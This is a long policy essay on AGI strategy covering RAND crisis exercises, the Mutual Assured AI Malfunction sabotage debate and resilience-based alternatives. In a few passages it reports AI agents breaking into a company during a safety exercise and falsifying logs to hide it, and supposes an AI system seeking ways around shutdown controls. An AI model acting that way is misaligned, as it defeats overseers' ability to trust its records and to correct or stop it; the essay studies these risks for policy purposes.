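An analyst in Wohlstetter's tradition would then try to redesign the policy. His team kept overseas bases as a source of fuel but removed the parked bombers, which were the dangerous part. A government might similarly let vetted firms and allies use the most capable models on computers that the developers control. This would keep much of the benefit of wide adoption, and the developers could withdraw a model that went wrong. But rival governments would still be shut out, so they might worry more about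 falling behind.

The checklist makes side effects harder to overlook, but it cannot settle whether the redesigned policy is better. Wohlstetter's team could convert tankers, radar stations and lost bombers into the cost of destroying a target. The five AGI problems have no common unit, so two officials who agree on every effect of a policy might still disagree about adopting it if one fears terrorists more and the other fears China more.

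### The day after

Governments also need to know what they would do if a strategy failed, and RAND has rehearsed crises to try to find out. In the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union broke up, its analysts ran policy exercises for the Air Force on the spread of nuclear weapons. In each one, a team had to work out policies for an imaginary president in a future where somebody had used nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises with more than 200 participants from the government, Congress, the armed services, the press and research organisations in Washington. The scenarios covered the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia.

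Most participants in the exercises judged that plans like Desert Shield, the recent buildup of a huge American force in Saudi Arabia before the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, would be seriously deficient against an enemy with even a few nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. In the Soviet and South Asian scenarios they mostly preferred to stay out, because they saw no vital American interest immediately at risk. In the Middle East and Korea, most favoured military action without relying on nuclear weapons. Millot and colleagues called the project "fundamentally exploratory".

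RAND later used the method for information warfare and then adapted it to AGI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, which concerns a cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls. Because AGI's effects are so large and uncertain, they think the United States will probably develop policy on it mainly through crises rather than in advance, and that officials should therefore find out beforehand what they would need in a crisis.

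An exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play the president's senior national security advisers, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor runs the meeting. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. They discuss what to recommend, then receive a second briefing in which the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. Some groups finish by working out what the government could have done earlier. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts search the notes for the judgments that decisions depended on, the capabilities that players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", that nobody had written.

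### Two Moonshots

The first of these exercises RAND reported on was Two Moonshots, which it ran six times. In the first part, players learn from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its system has passed a performance threshold that the company claims amounts to AGI.

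*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) recounts that the players first had to decide what to believe. A programme with a 12-month deadline implies a claim about how close AGI is, and the company was making such a claim openly. The players wanted the government to be able to check claims like these and to judge quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. They also wanted a framework for working with AI companies.

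Many players recommended investing capital in AI and relaxing energy regulations so that American companies could move faster. Some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified government data. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety would give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

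This split is the most informative result. Players who had read the same intelligence reports gave opposite advice because they disagreed about what AGI would do and about what the government should be trying to achieve. A better briefing on Chinese spending would not have resolved either disagreement, but research on whether an early lead lasts might resolve the first.

The exercises can also show that information is missing or that nobody has a plan. If group after group asks how to test a company's claim and no official can answer, the government has learned something useful. Rich Girven of RAND, writing after 52 runs of nine scenarios, described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total at hundreds of simulations, and the groups have become more varied. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues,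 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic that follows the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

Repeated runs of a RAND scenario cannot show how likely the event is, because every run begins with the event already under way. The fact that six groups want to speed up American research does not show that speeding up would work. The players in Two Moonshots all advised the American president, so the exercise gives little evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond.

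In 1956, RAND's own analysts described a similar fault in military war games. In the games they criticised, a Soviet attack devastated the United States but never prevented a devastating reply, and officials took this as confirmation that their plans would deter an attack. The analysts' report pointed out that the designers had mostly assumed how much warning the bombers would get, instead of leaving the enemy free to reduce it. Likewise, an exercise that assumes China is racing to build AGI cannot show that it is. Readers of the results could easily forget this, particularly when the players are senior officials and the scenario resembles the news.

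### Choosing without agreed numbers

Wohlstetter's team worked with aircraft whose range and cost they knew or could estimate closely. AI analysts can measure how well current models perform on tests, but they cannot yet say what a given score would mean for the balance of power. They also lack an agreed threshold for AGI. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require human-level performance on every intellectual task, while others depend on a system's ability to become superhuman quickly. In Two Moonshots, players' estimates of how much time they had to act depended on what they meant by AGI.

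Choosing a criterion is a problem even with good numbers. Wohlstetter found that overseas bases were poor places to keep bombers, but he was judging only one of their uses. In a reply in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, he called them "indispensable" and said they had important military, political and economic roles he had not examined. An airfield that was a bad place to keep B-47s might still persuade an ally that the Americans would come to its defense. Similarly, an AGI strategy that looks best when judged by the size of the lead over China may look reckless when judged by the chance of keeping people in control.

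Defenders of systems analysis answer that when nobody can calculate the best strategy, analysts should look for one that does tolerably well across many possible futures. *Setting Global Defense Strategy in the Face of Uncertainty* (Gompert, Davis and colleagues, 2008) applied this approach to American defence policy, comparing the effectiveness, risks and costs of whole strategies while allowing for disagreement about the strategic outlook. The AGI Rideout strategy, which emphasises resilience, rests on a similar preference.

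An example with invented scores out of ten shows how this can work. Suppose a crash programme to build AGI scores 10 if the first country to get there gains a lasting lead and 1 if it does not. Waiting scores 2 in the first case and 9 in the second. A middle policy of testing models, protecting them from theft and preparing emergency plans scores 7 in both. A policy's regret is the gap between its score and the best score available in the same future. The largest regret is 8 for both the crash programme and waiting, and 3 for the middle policy. The middle policy also has the best average score whenever the chance of a lasting lead is between about 29 and 67 percent. People who disagree widely about the odds could therefore still agree on what to do.

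The answer depends on which futures the analysts include. Suppose they add one in which any attempt to build AGI ends in loss of control, so waiting scores 10 and the other policies score 1. The middle policy's largest regret then rises to 9, and waiting becomes the safest choice. The basing study had a similar weakness. Its recommendations held up against more Soviet bombers because they relied on warning. That same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman found in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that these defences would be "entirely ineffective" against a ballistic missile that arrived with almost no warning. They discovered this in time because they kept asking what the enemy might do next. AI strategists need the same habit because AI capabilities are changing faster than bombers did.

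Preparing for many futures can be fairly cheap. The 1956 report recommended that the Air Force immediately commit less than $60 million for research, testing and other work that took a long time, and decide on the rest of the programme later. AI analysts look for similar "no-regrets" measures, worth taking however the technology develops. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought two members of Congress together with security experts to identify such steps against misuse, proliferation and loss of control. Protecting power and water systems from cyberattack is a likely candidate because it helps whether the attacker is a state, a criminal or an AI system.

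Such measures don't settle the hardest choice, which is whether to try to outrun China or seek an understanding with it. Players on either side of that question in Two Moonshots could have agreed on better ways to test a company's claims and still given the president opposite advice.

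## The case for deterring rivals by threatening their AI projects

A government that cannot count on outpacing a rival or trust it to hold back could threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the case for this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect states to sabotage a rival's aggressive bid to dominate others through AI before it succeeds, and they think this prospect may deter any state from trying. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD). Their strategy also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive, but most of the debate has been about sabotage.

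### Why rivals would want to stop the project

According to Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, a state that built superintelligence first and kept it under control could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. It might even escape nuclear retaliation, for example through much better missile defences. Promises of good behaviour would not help much, since Russia would hardly rely on an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

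If the state loses control of a superintelligence, the system endangers every other country, including the state's allies. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether it expects the project to succeed or go wrong. This is one of the stronger parts of the argument, since governments that disagree about how likely misalignment is could still agree that they don't want a rival to build superintelligence.

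*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the danger would be greatest during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. A country a few months ahead when a recursion began might end it with an overwhelming lead. Human supervision would also be at its weakest just as the systems were changing most quickly.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubted that any country would get so far ahead. They wrote that China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model, and that nuclear powers could probably harden their forces against an AI-enabled attack. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a small gap today is weak evidence of how large the gap would be during a recursion. They added that most leading AI companies are planning for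 a recursion, and that states cannot stake their security on the companies being wrong. The companies' plans are a good reason for governments to take the possibility seriously, but they don't show that a recursion would be as fast as the argument requires.

States also have the means to interfere. Leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, and think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could defend itself, but doing so would slow it down relative to its competitors.

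### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, a term from nuclear strategy for a series of increasingly severe steps. Theirs runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, and then to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state would begin near the bottom. Each step would show the rival that the state objected more strongly and was willing to go further, and would give the rival a chance to stop.

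They also propose measures to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a general offensive. They would be able to disable a project by cyberattack, so that they don't have to use missiles. They would stop smugglers from supplying AI chips to rogue regimes and extremists, who might not respond to threats as governments do. Developers would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

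The last group of measures concerns information. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections that would let states tell an attempt to build superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI, perhaps with AI inspectors that could check a data centre without revealing its owner's secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose regular talks to clarify red lines, the thresholds that would provoke a response, and advise states not to fortify their projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation.

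These inspections are essential because, as Schelling argued, a threat works only if the enemy expects to be left alone when he complies. Chinese leaders would need to know which work is safe to continue, and the Americans would need a way to confirm that China is doing only that work.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to prefer deterrence. In a race, each side speeds up its own work and tries to slow its rival. If each side can stop the other, both slow down, which leaves more time to make the systems safe.

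### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threatener would destroy | A whole society | An AI project |
| When it would act | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Whether the victim could rebuild | Perhaps never | Probably, given time and money |
| The forbidden act | Launching nuclear weapons | Approaching superintelligence, which can look like ordinary AI work |
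| What has to stay exposed | Both sides' cities | Both sides' data centres |

The difference in timing makes MAIM's threat more believable in one respect. Once a country's cities are in ruins, it gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, and Cold War strategists worried that a leader might see this and hold back. A state that sabotages a rival's AI project removes the danger it fears, so it has a motive to carry out the threat. But the victim still has its cities, government and nuclear weapons, so it can retaliate.

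Under MAD, each side protected its weapons and left its cities exposed. A data centre is a bit like a weapon, because rivals fear what it may produce, and a bit like a city, because its owner fears losing it. Wohlstetter would have wanted to protect it as a weapon, but under MAIM states leave it exposed like a city. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this "inverts the true logic" of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could carry out a successful first strike.

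Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they used MAD mainly to explain MAIM, which depends on features specific to AI. They describe MAIM as preemption rather than retaliation, and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. By RAND's definitions, the Iranian case is closer to prevention, since no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent. An attack on an AI project a few months short of superintelligence would be harder to classify, because the target would not have attacked anyone, but a government that waited might lose its last chance to respond.

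### Would anyone believe the threat?

Mazarr first criticised MAIM in a 2025 essay with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that either side's intelligence would be good enough to justify starting a war. They warned that each would watch the other's laboratories so anxiously that it might misread what it saw and attack, and they called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

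In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack early. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja present inspections and an agreed escalation ladder as ways to reduce a danger that already exists.

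This reply is only partly convincing. The fear would exist anyway, but a government that declares its rivals' data centres legitimate targets adds to it. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that international norms will become more accepting of sabotage against superintelligence projects, but such norms would also make an attack easier to justify on poor evidence.

The two sides also seem to have different targets in mind. An attacker might well have to hit hundreds of sites to cripple a country's whole AI industry, but it might be able to stop a single recursion by disabling only the few data centres large enough to run one. If so, the threat is more credible than the RAND critics allow, but it will become less credible as companies build more data centres of that size.

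Wildeford and Delaney focus on how the victim of an attack would respond. The United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war by attacking an American data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state could establish its resolve gradually by starting with mild steps and showing that it was ready to take harsher ones. David Abecassis agrees that such an escalation ladder may help establish resolve, though he is otherwise critical of MAIM in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives his own views.

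The American nuclear threat raises another problem for MAIM's defenders. Hendrycks and Khoja cite it as proof that a vague threat can deter, since no rival has taken down the US power grid. But if it protects the grid, it may also protect American data centres, which would make the United States much harder to sabotage than China.

### Would sabotage work?

Even a state willing to attack might not achieve much. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim could rebuild its data centres, move its work elsewhere, or spread it over many sites. Abecassis thinks that most forms of sabotage would only delay a project. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. He has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both countries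 continued more slowly, and he has not yet seen even physical attacks stop AI development in a game. He admits that this is a small sample, and the results of such games depend heavily on what their designers assume.

The threat of sabotage may not deter a state if sabotage would only delay its project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observed that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose, for illustration, that a project costs $200 billion and rivals would stop it nine times out of ten. A government that valued success at more than $2 trillion would still expect to gain by going ahead, and the prize that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is the power to dominate the world. To deter such a government, its rivals would have to stop the project almost every time or threaten something it valued more than the project. Abecassis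 warns that threatening something else would turn a threat to make the project fail into a threat of punishment, with a much greater risk of war. He allows that a cautious government might hold back from a gamble it would probably lose, even if the expected gain outweighed the cost.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If others reserved their worst threats for the most dangerous methods, above all a recursion, the rival might choose safer ones. And if it fortified its projects and refused to talk, everyone would know its intentions and could respond. This is a reasonable defence, but of a more modest policy, in which sabotage slows the race without ending it. The value of that policy would depend on what people did with the extra time.

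They also reject the objection that a victim might not know who had attacked it, arguing that the risk of sabotage can deter regardless of who carries it out. That may be true, but a government is supposed to use the lower steps of the ladder to show a rival that it objects. A developer might mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary technical fault and so learn nothing about what that government wanted.

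A further problem, *Against racing to AGI* observes, is that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. States would have no options between espionage and open war. A commenter defending the deterrence proposal under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that a state could threaten to sabotage any large data centre that a rival started to build underground. That would extend the threat to construction work, long before anyone had crossed the line the threat was meant to enforce.

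### Would the balance hold?

Some critics make the objection using game theory, in which a balance is stable if neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. MAD met this test, but under MAIM a state may be tempted to race whenever it thinks the sabotage might fail. Critics who treat the prize as infinite conclude that racing is always the better choice, but an infinite prize would justify any risk for even the smallest chance of success. Treating human extinction as an infinite loss leads to the opposite conclusion, that racing is never worth the risk. With finite stakes, the answer depends on the odds and on how much governments fear a shared disaster, as in Root's models of the race between the United States and China.

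In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg Opinion column of September 2026, Kluth compares the AI race to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He also recalls Schelling's picture of two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, but either can act in ways that make an accident more likely. MAIM might deter in the same way. A state would only have to convince its rival that a dispute over a data centre might escalate out of control, not that it would certainly bomb one. This makes the threat easier to believe, but only because the danger of an unintended war is real.

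Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They write that without cooperative measures "escalation is unavoidable" even between rational states. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until governments can move to verified limits, and they think the threat of sabotage would help bring those limits about. States would be unlikely to accept a halt in development that nobody could enforce, but they might agree to inspections if the alternative was a race in which each side could attack the other. On this account, little would keep MAIM stable if talks on limits failed.

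### Where the line is

Abecassis's main objection concerns the red line. He lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which are that the line must be impossible to avoid when doing the forbidden thing, possible for others to monitor, and possible to state clearly. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this line comes far too late, because some people expect such research to advance so fast that nobody could detect it and respond in time.

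A state would also approach the line gradually. AI systems already help with AI research and will do more of it with each new model, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call "salami slicing". Outsiders can't easily monitor only the dangerous abilities, since a model that improves at programming will probably also improve at AI research. Even developers find it hard to predict what a new model will do, and they can add to its abilities after training it.

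Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and courts apply the word "reasonable" without a precise definition. They concede that a threat against something as vague as "AGI" would not work, and expect governments to make their lines clearer by talking to each other.

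Their examples show that a state can leave its response vague. But everyone would know if a cyberattack had blacked out the eastern United States, and a court hears evidence before deciding what was reasonable. A recursion would take place inside a company's computers, where a foreign government might not know it had begun. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that rivals would find each other's progress harder to observe than the paper allows.

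Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the state needs inspections to know when the rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage. He thinks the state could avoid this only by threatening something else, such as ordinary AI projects or targets outside AI, which the rival would have good reason to resist as blackmail.

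He proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, suggested something similar in TIME in 2023, writing that countries that had agreed to halt frontier AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Factories and data centres are much easier to see than a change in how a company does its research. But governments would be holding back useful AI along with the dangerous kind, which Hendrycks and colleagues had hoped to avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier lines with wider safety margins, so the remaining disagreement is about how much AI development to give up.

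### A description or a policy?

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as the default, the situation the AI powers are already in, but they also recommend it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that MAIM "will become the default regime", then says that for it to work the United States "must make clear" that any destabilising AI project will provoke retaliation. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety has urged policymakers to put the strategy into action.

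Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred the two claims. A defender who commented on their article agreed that the paper could have been clearer, and distinguished the claims. The descriptive claim is that states can already watch and cripple each other's largest AI projects, and would have reason to do so if one pulled far ahead or seemed about to lose control. The recommendation is that states should keep things that way as technology changes, for instance by not dispersing or fortifying their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja later described the default as "unstructured preemption", which MAIM's measures would turn into something more orderly. So they think the temptation to attack already exists, but governments would still have to build the deterrence.

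Much of the case for adopting MAIM as a policy depends on its claim that states are bound to threaten one another's AI projects. If they are, it makes sense to agree on rules for doing it, but if they are not, a government that adopted MAIM would be introducing the threat itself. Abecassis asks why we don't already see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Secret sabotage might go unreported, but a secret threat deters nobody. Mazarr, writing after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, found little sign that the American or Chinese government thinks in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

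Governments could also reject the arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney sketch an alternative in which the United States hides and fortifies its AI projects and promises massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They call this risky, but it would preserve the chance of an American victory, which MAIM would give up.

The debate has continued through 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) refers readers to Abecassis and to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang for differing views. Mueller, who had criticised MAIM in 2025 with Rehman and Mazarr, later wrote the AGI Rideout strategy with David Frelinger. If both powers made their AI industries as resilient as Frelinger and Mueller advise, they would gradually lose the ability to sabotage each other, on which MAIM depends.

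## The case for restraint and resilience instead of threats

RAND researchers who criticize MAIM draw a different lesson from the Cold War. They think that peace between the superpowers depended on each side's confidence that no surprise attack could disarm it, and that leaders became less dangerous to one another as this confidence grew. Some of them now propose ways to build similar confidence before AGI arrives.

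### What steadied the nuclear rivalry

The most important change was that both sides made their weapons harder to destroy. In 1960 the United States sent its first submarine armed with Polaris missiles on patrol, and two years later it began putting Minuteman missiles in underground silos. The Soviet Union protected its forces in similar ways later in the decade. After that, neither side could destroy enough of the other's weapons to escape retaliation. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said in 1962 that the balance of terror might be more stable once both sides could reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack. In effect, he had accepted Schelling's argument that both sides should have well-protected weapons.

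Protected forces also gave leaders time. A president who might lose his missiles within half an hour has a strong reason to launch on warning, which means firing as soon as radars or satellites report an attack. If the report is false, he has started the war. A president with submarines at sea can absorb the attack, find out what happened and then decide how to respond. In the 1950s, RAND had suggested a compromise for bombers, in which crews would take off on warning but turn back unless they received a further order. Nobody could recall a missile, however, and both superpowers kept the option of launching their silo-based missiles on warning.

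Arms control made the balance easier to predict. In 1972 the two governments limited their missile launchers and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each only two defended sites. The treaty deliberately left both populations exposed, because a country with a nationwide defence might have thought it could attack first and shoot down the weakened reply. Each government also promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. Satellites could count submarines in the shipyards but could not find them at sea, so each side knew the size of the other's force without being able to destroy it. The limits left a large gap because they did not cover warheads, and both sides kept fitting more of them to each missile.

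The last development was direct communication. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington, and he announced the final settlement over Radio Moscow to save time. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which opened on 30 August 1963. It used teleprinters because written messages are harder to misunderstand than a conversation through interpreters. The two governments first made serious use of it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war.

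Nobody can say how much each of these changes contributed, because they came within about a dozen years of one another and relations were also improving for other reasons.

### Riding out the arrival of AGI

Frelinger and Mueller base their model on these developments. They worry most about the belief that the first state to reach AGI will dominate the rest, which could cause a war even if it is wrong. As Mueller argued in the Perry World House and RAND collection, a government might attack to prevent a disarming strike that its rival could never have carried out.

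An unsigned blog review, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), gives a fuller account of their paper, though an anonymous summary deserves some caution. According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller think that sprinting to AGI depends on too many assumptions at once. The United States would have to get there first, gain the benefits quickly, avoid an attack in the meantime, keep its lead, and cope with the disruption at home. If each of these had an independent 80 percent chance of happening, the chance of all five would be only about 33 percent. The five are probably linked, so that figure is only an illustration, but a strategy that needs all of them is less likely to succeed than any single assumption suggests.

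Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as quickly as they appear. The review describes the first part as hardening and dispersing infrastructure, adding spare capacity and protecting key people. Both parts are forms of deterrence by denial. A rival that tried to stop American AI development by sabotage would find that the work continued, and one with a new AI weapon would expect the United States to counter it before it brought any lasting gain.

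Mueller had earlier grouped the ways of preventing attacks on AGI projects into three types. A state can protect the projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals and reward them for holding back, for instance by sharing technology. He saw a serious weakness in retaliation, because a victim of covert sabotage may not know whom to punish. Protection doesn't require identifying the attacker, which is a good reason to rely on it.

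The strategy sets no target date for AGI and no limits on research. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, and to keep its leaders' options open afterwards. This neutrality is useful because experts disagree about whether speed is dangerous. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the long uncertain period before AGI is the main danger, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage sees the pace itself as the problem, since competitors already cut corners on safety. A government can protect its power grid without settling this dispute. But if Brundage is right, a strategy that does nothing about the pace fails to address one of the main causes of accidents.

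According to the *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT*, Frelinger and Mueller also propose a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for threatening developments abroad. The reviewer sees a contradiction, because critics of MAIM doubt that a state can tell when a rival is approaching AGI, yet the new centre would have to spot dangerous uses of AI in time to counter them. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a new drone or missile defence has to go through trials and production, which satellites and spies may notice, whereas a change in a model's abilities may leave no outward trace. The objection is stronger for cyber weapons, which an enemy can test entirely on its own computers.

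The reviewer also doubts that the strategy would be cheap, since duplicated data centres and new defences would take up money and engineers while rivals could put theirs into research. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, rejects the idea that resilience conflicts with competitiveness, and treats managing risk as a core part of competing. Who is right depends on how long the contest lasts. Spare capacity is a burden in a two-year contest, but the ability to absorb failures may give a country an advantage over twenty years.

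### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's argument starts from the forecast that superintelligence will emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", faster in some fields than in others. He thinks causes in biology and strategic decision-making interact in ways too complicated for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even when AI makes a discovery, people will often need years to validate it and turn it into products. So he expects no single moment when one country could seize control of the rest.

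Mazarr does expect a series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist group trying to make a pathogen with AI, or an AI system causing harm without anyone's instructions. In one such incident, in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to the Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. It was a serious failure of control, but it brought no government closer to dominating another. Mazarr's strategy for such a world, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts.

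Mazarr begins with restraint, proposing that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would make the promise official doctrine, be open about its posture, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. The two governments could also work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Chinese leaders who believed the promise would have less reason to strike first or hide their work. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. Root's simplest model, in which sabotage is each side's best move, shows why a government might break its word if it could do so safely.

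Mazarr also wants the United States to gather as much intelligence as possible on AI programmes in China and elsewhere, to notice signs of misuse or loss of control, and to be able to trace attacks. A government that can see its rival advancing gradually has less cause to imagine a secret breakthrough. This call for close monitoring is in tension with his complaint that MAIM would make each side watch the other too anxiously. However, a government that misread the evidence under MAIM might attack a data centre, whereas under Mazarr's strategy it would spend more on research or defence.

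Mazarr also wants the United States to keep investing in AI, so that it never falls far enough behind to consider desperate measures. This investment would reassure the United States more than its rival. Mazarr speaks of staying even, but by his own account American officials expect to stay ahead. If China is equally determined not to fall behind, both governments are still racing, although each may be content with parity.

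The strategy centres on resilience, whereas MAIM centres on sabotage. The United States would hide, disperse, defend and harden its AI infrastructure and build in spare capacity. Beyond the AI industry, it would protect essential services, greatly improve cybersecurity, train the public, and prepare institutions to keep working when some of their systems fail. Mazarr aims to recreate guaranteed retaliation, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

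He therefore keeps a threat, but directs it at attacks rather than research. This removes much of the difficulty that MAIM's defenders have with red lines, because a missile strike on a data centre is far easier to recognise than a rival's approach to superintelligence. Covert sabotage remains hard to punish for the reason Mueller gave, so the strategy has to rely on making it useless.

A rival might also misread the preparations. The *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* warns that Beijing could take hardening and dispersal as signs that Washington was about to attempt a breakout. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly advise against fortifying AI projects. The reasoning behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty suggests both sides of this dispute are partly right. Cold War strategists welcomed protection for retaliatory weapons but feared protection that might let a country attack without suffering retaliation.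 By that reasoning, defending hospitals and power stations against cyberattack should cause little alarm, while a fortified data centre would alarm rivals to the extent that they expected it to produce a decisive weapon. A government that wanted to reassure others would therefore protect hospitals and power stations first.

### If the lead is unbeatable, or the system is the threat

A missile submarine built in 1965 was still a formidable deterrent ten years later, but a well-protected data centre running last year's AI model might be nearly useless if a rival's systems had begun to improve themselves rapidly. In that case, the *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* argues, riding out the transition might "merely postpone strategic irrelevance".

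Mazarr replies that he expects progress to be gradual and uneven. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which sets out arguments on both sides, partly supports him. If reaching superintelligence took months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond, though an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms could catch it unprepared. Mazarr accepts that his view would change if there were a single profound threshold, and says that his strategy has "shock absorbers" for that case. He does not explain how they would help a country that could no longer catch up. Such a country would still have its nuclear weapons, and the value of resilience would depend on whether those weapons could still deter.

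Resilience is more useful against a misaligned system than this objection suggests, at least while the damage is limited. In RAND's exercises on rogue AI agents, Smith and colleagues found that players wanted most of their tools ready before the crisis. Their priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan. A hospital that can work without its computer network will cope better with a shutdown, whether a foreign intelligence service or an uncontrolled AI agent caused it.

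Other resilience measures could make loss of control worse. An AI system that runs on hidden, dispersed data centres with plenty of spare capacity is hard for an enemy to destroy, but also hard for its owner to switch off. Mazarr includes AI alignment and control in his programme but does not discuss this conflict. During the Cold War, American engineers fitted many nuclear weapons with coded locks, so that a weapon could survive an attack and still be useless to anyone without authority to fire it. Developers could similarly build shutdown controls into the AI systems they protect, but this would be only a partial remedy, because an AI system, unlike a bomb, might look for a way around the controls.

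MAIM's supporters can also point out that Mazarr's strategy gives a government no means of stopping a foreign project that is about to go wrong. The government could limit the harm within its own borders, but otherwise it would have to persuade the other country to act and rely on early warning if persuasion failed.

### An AI hotline

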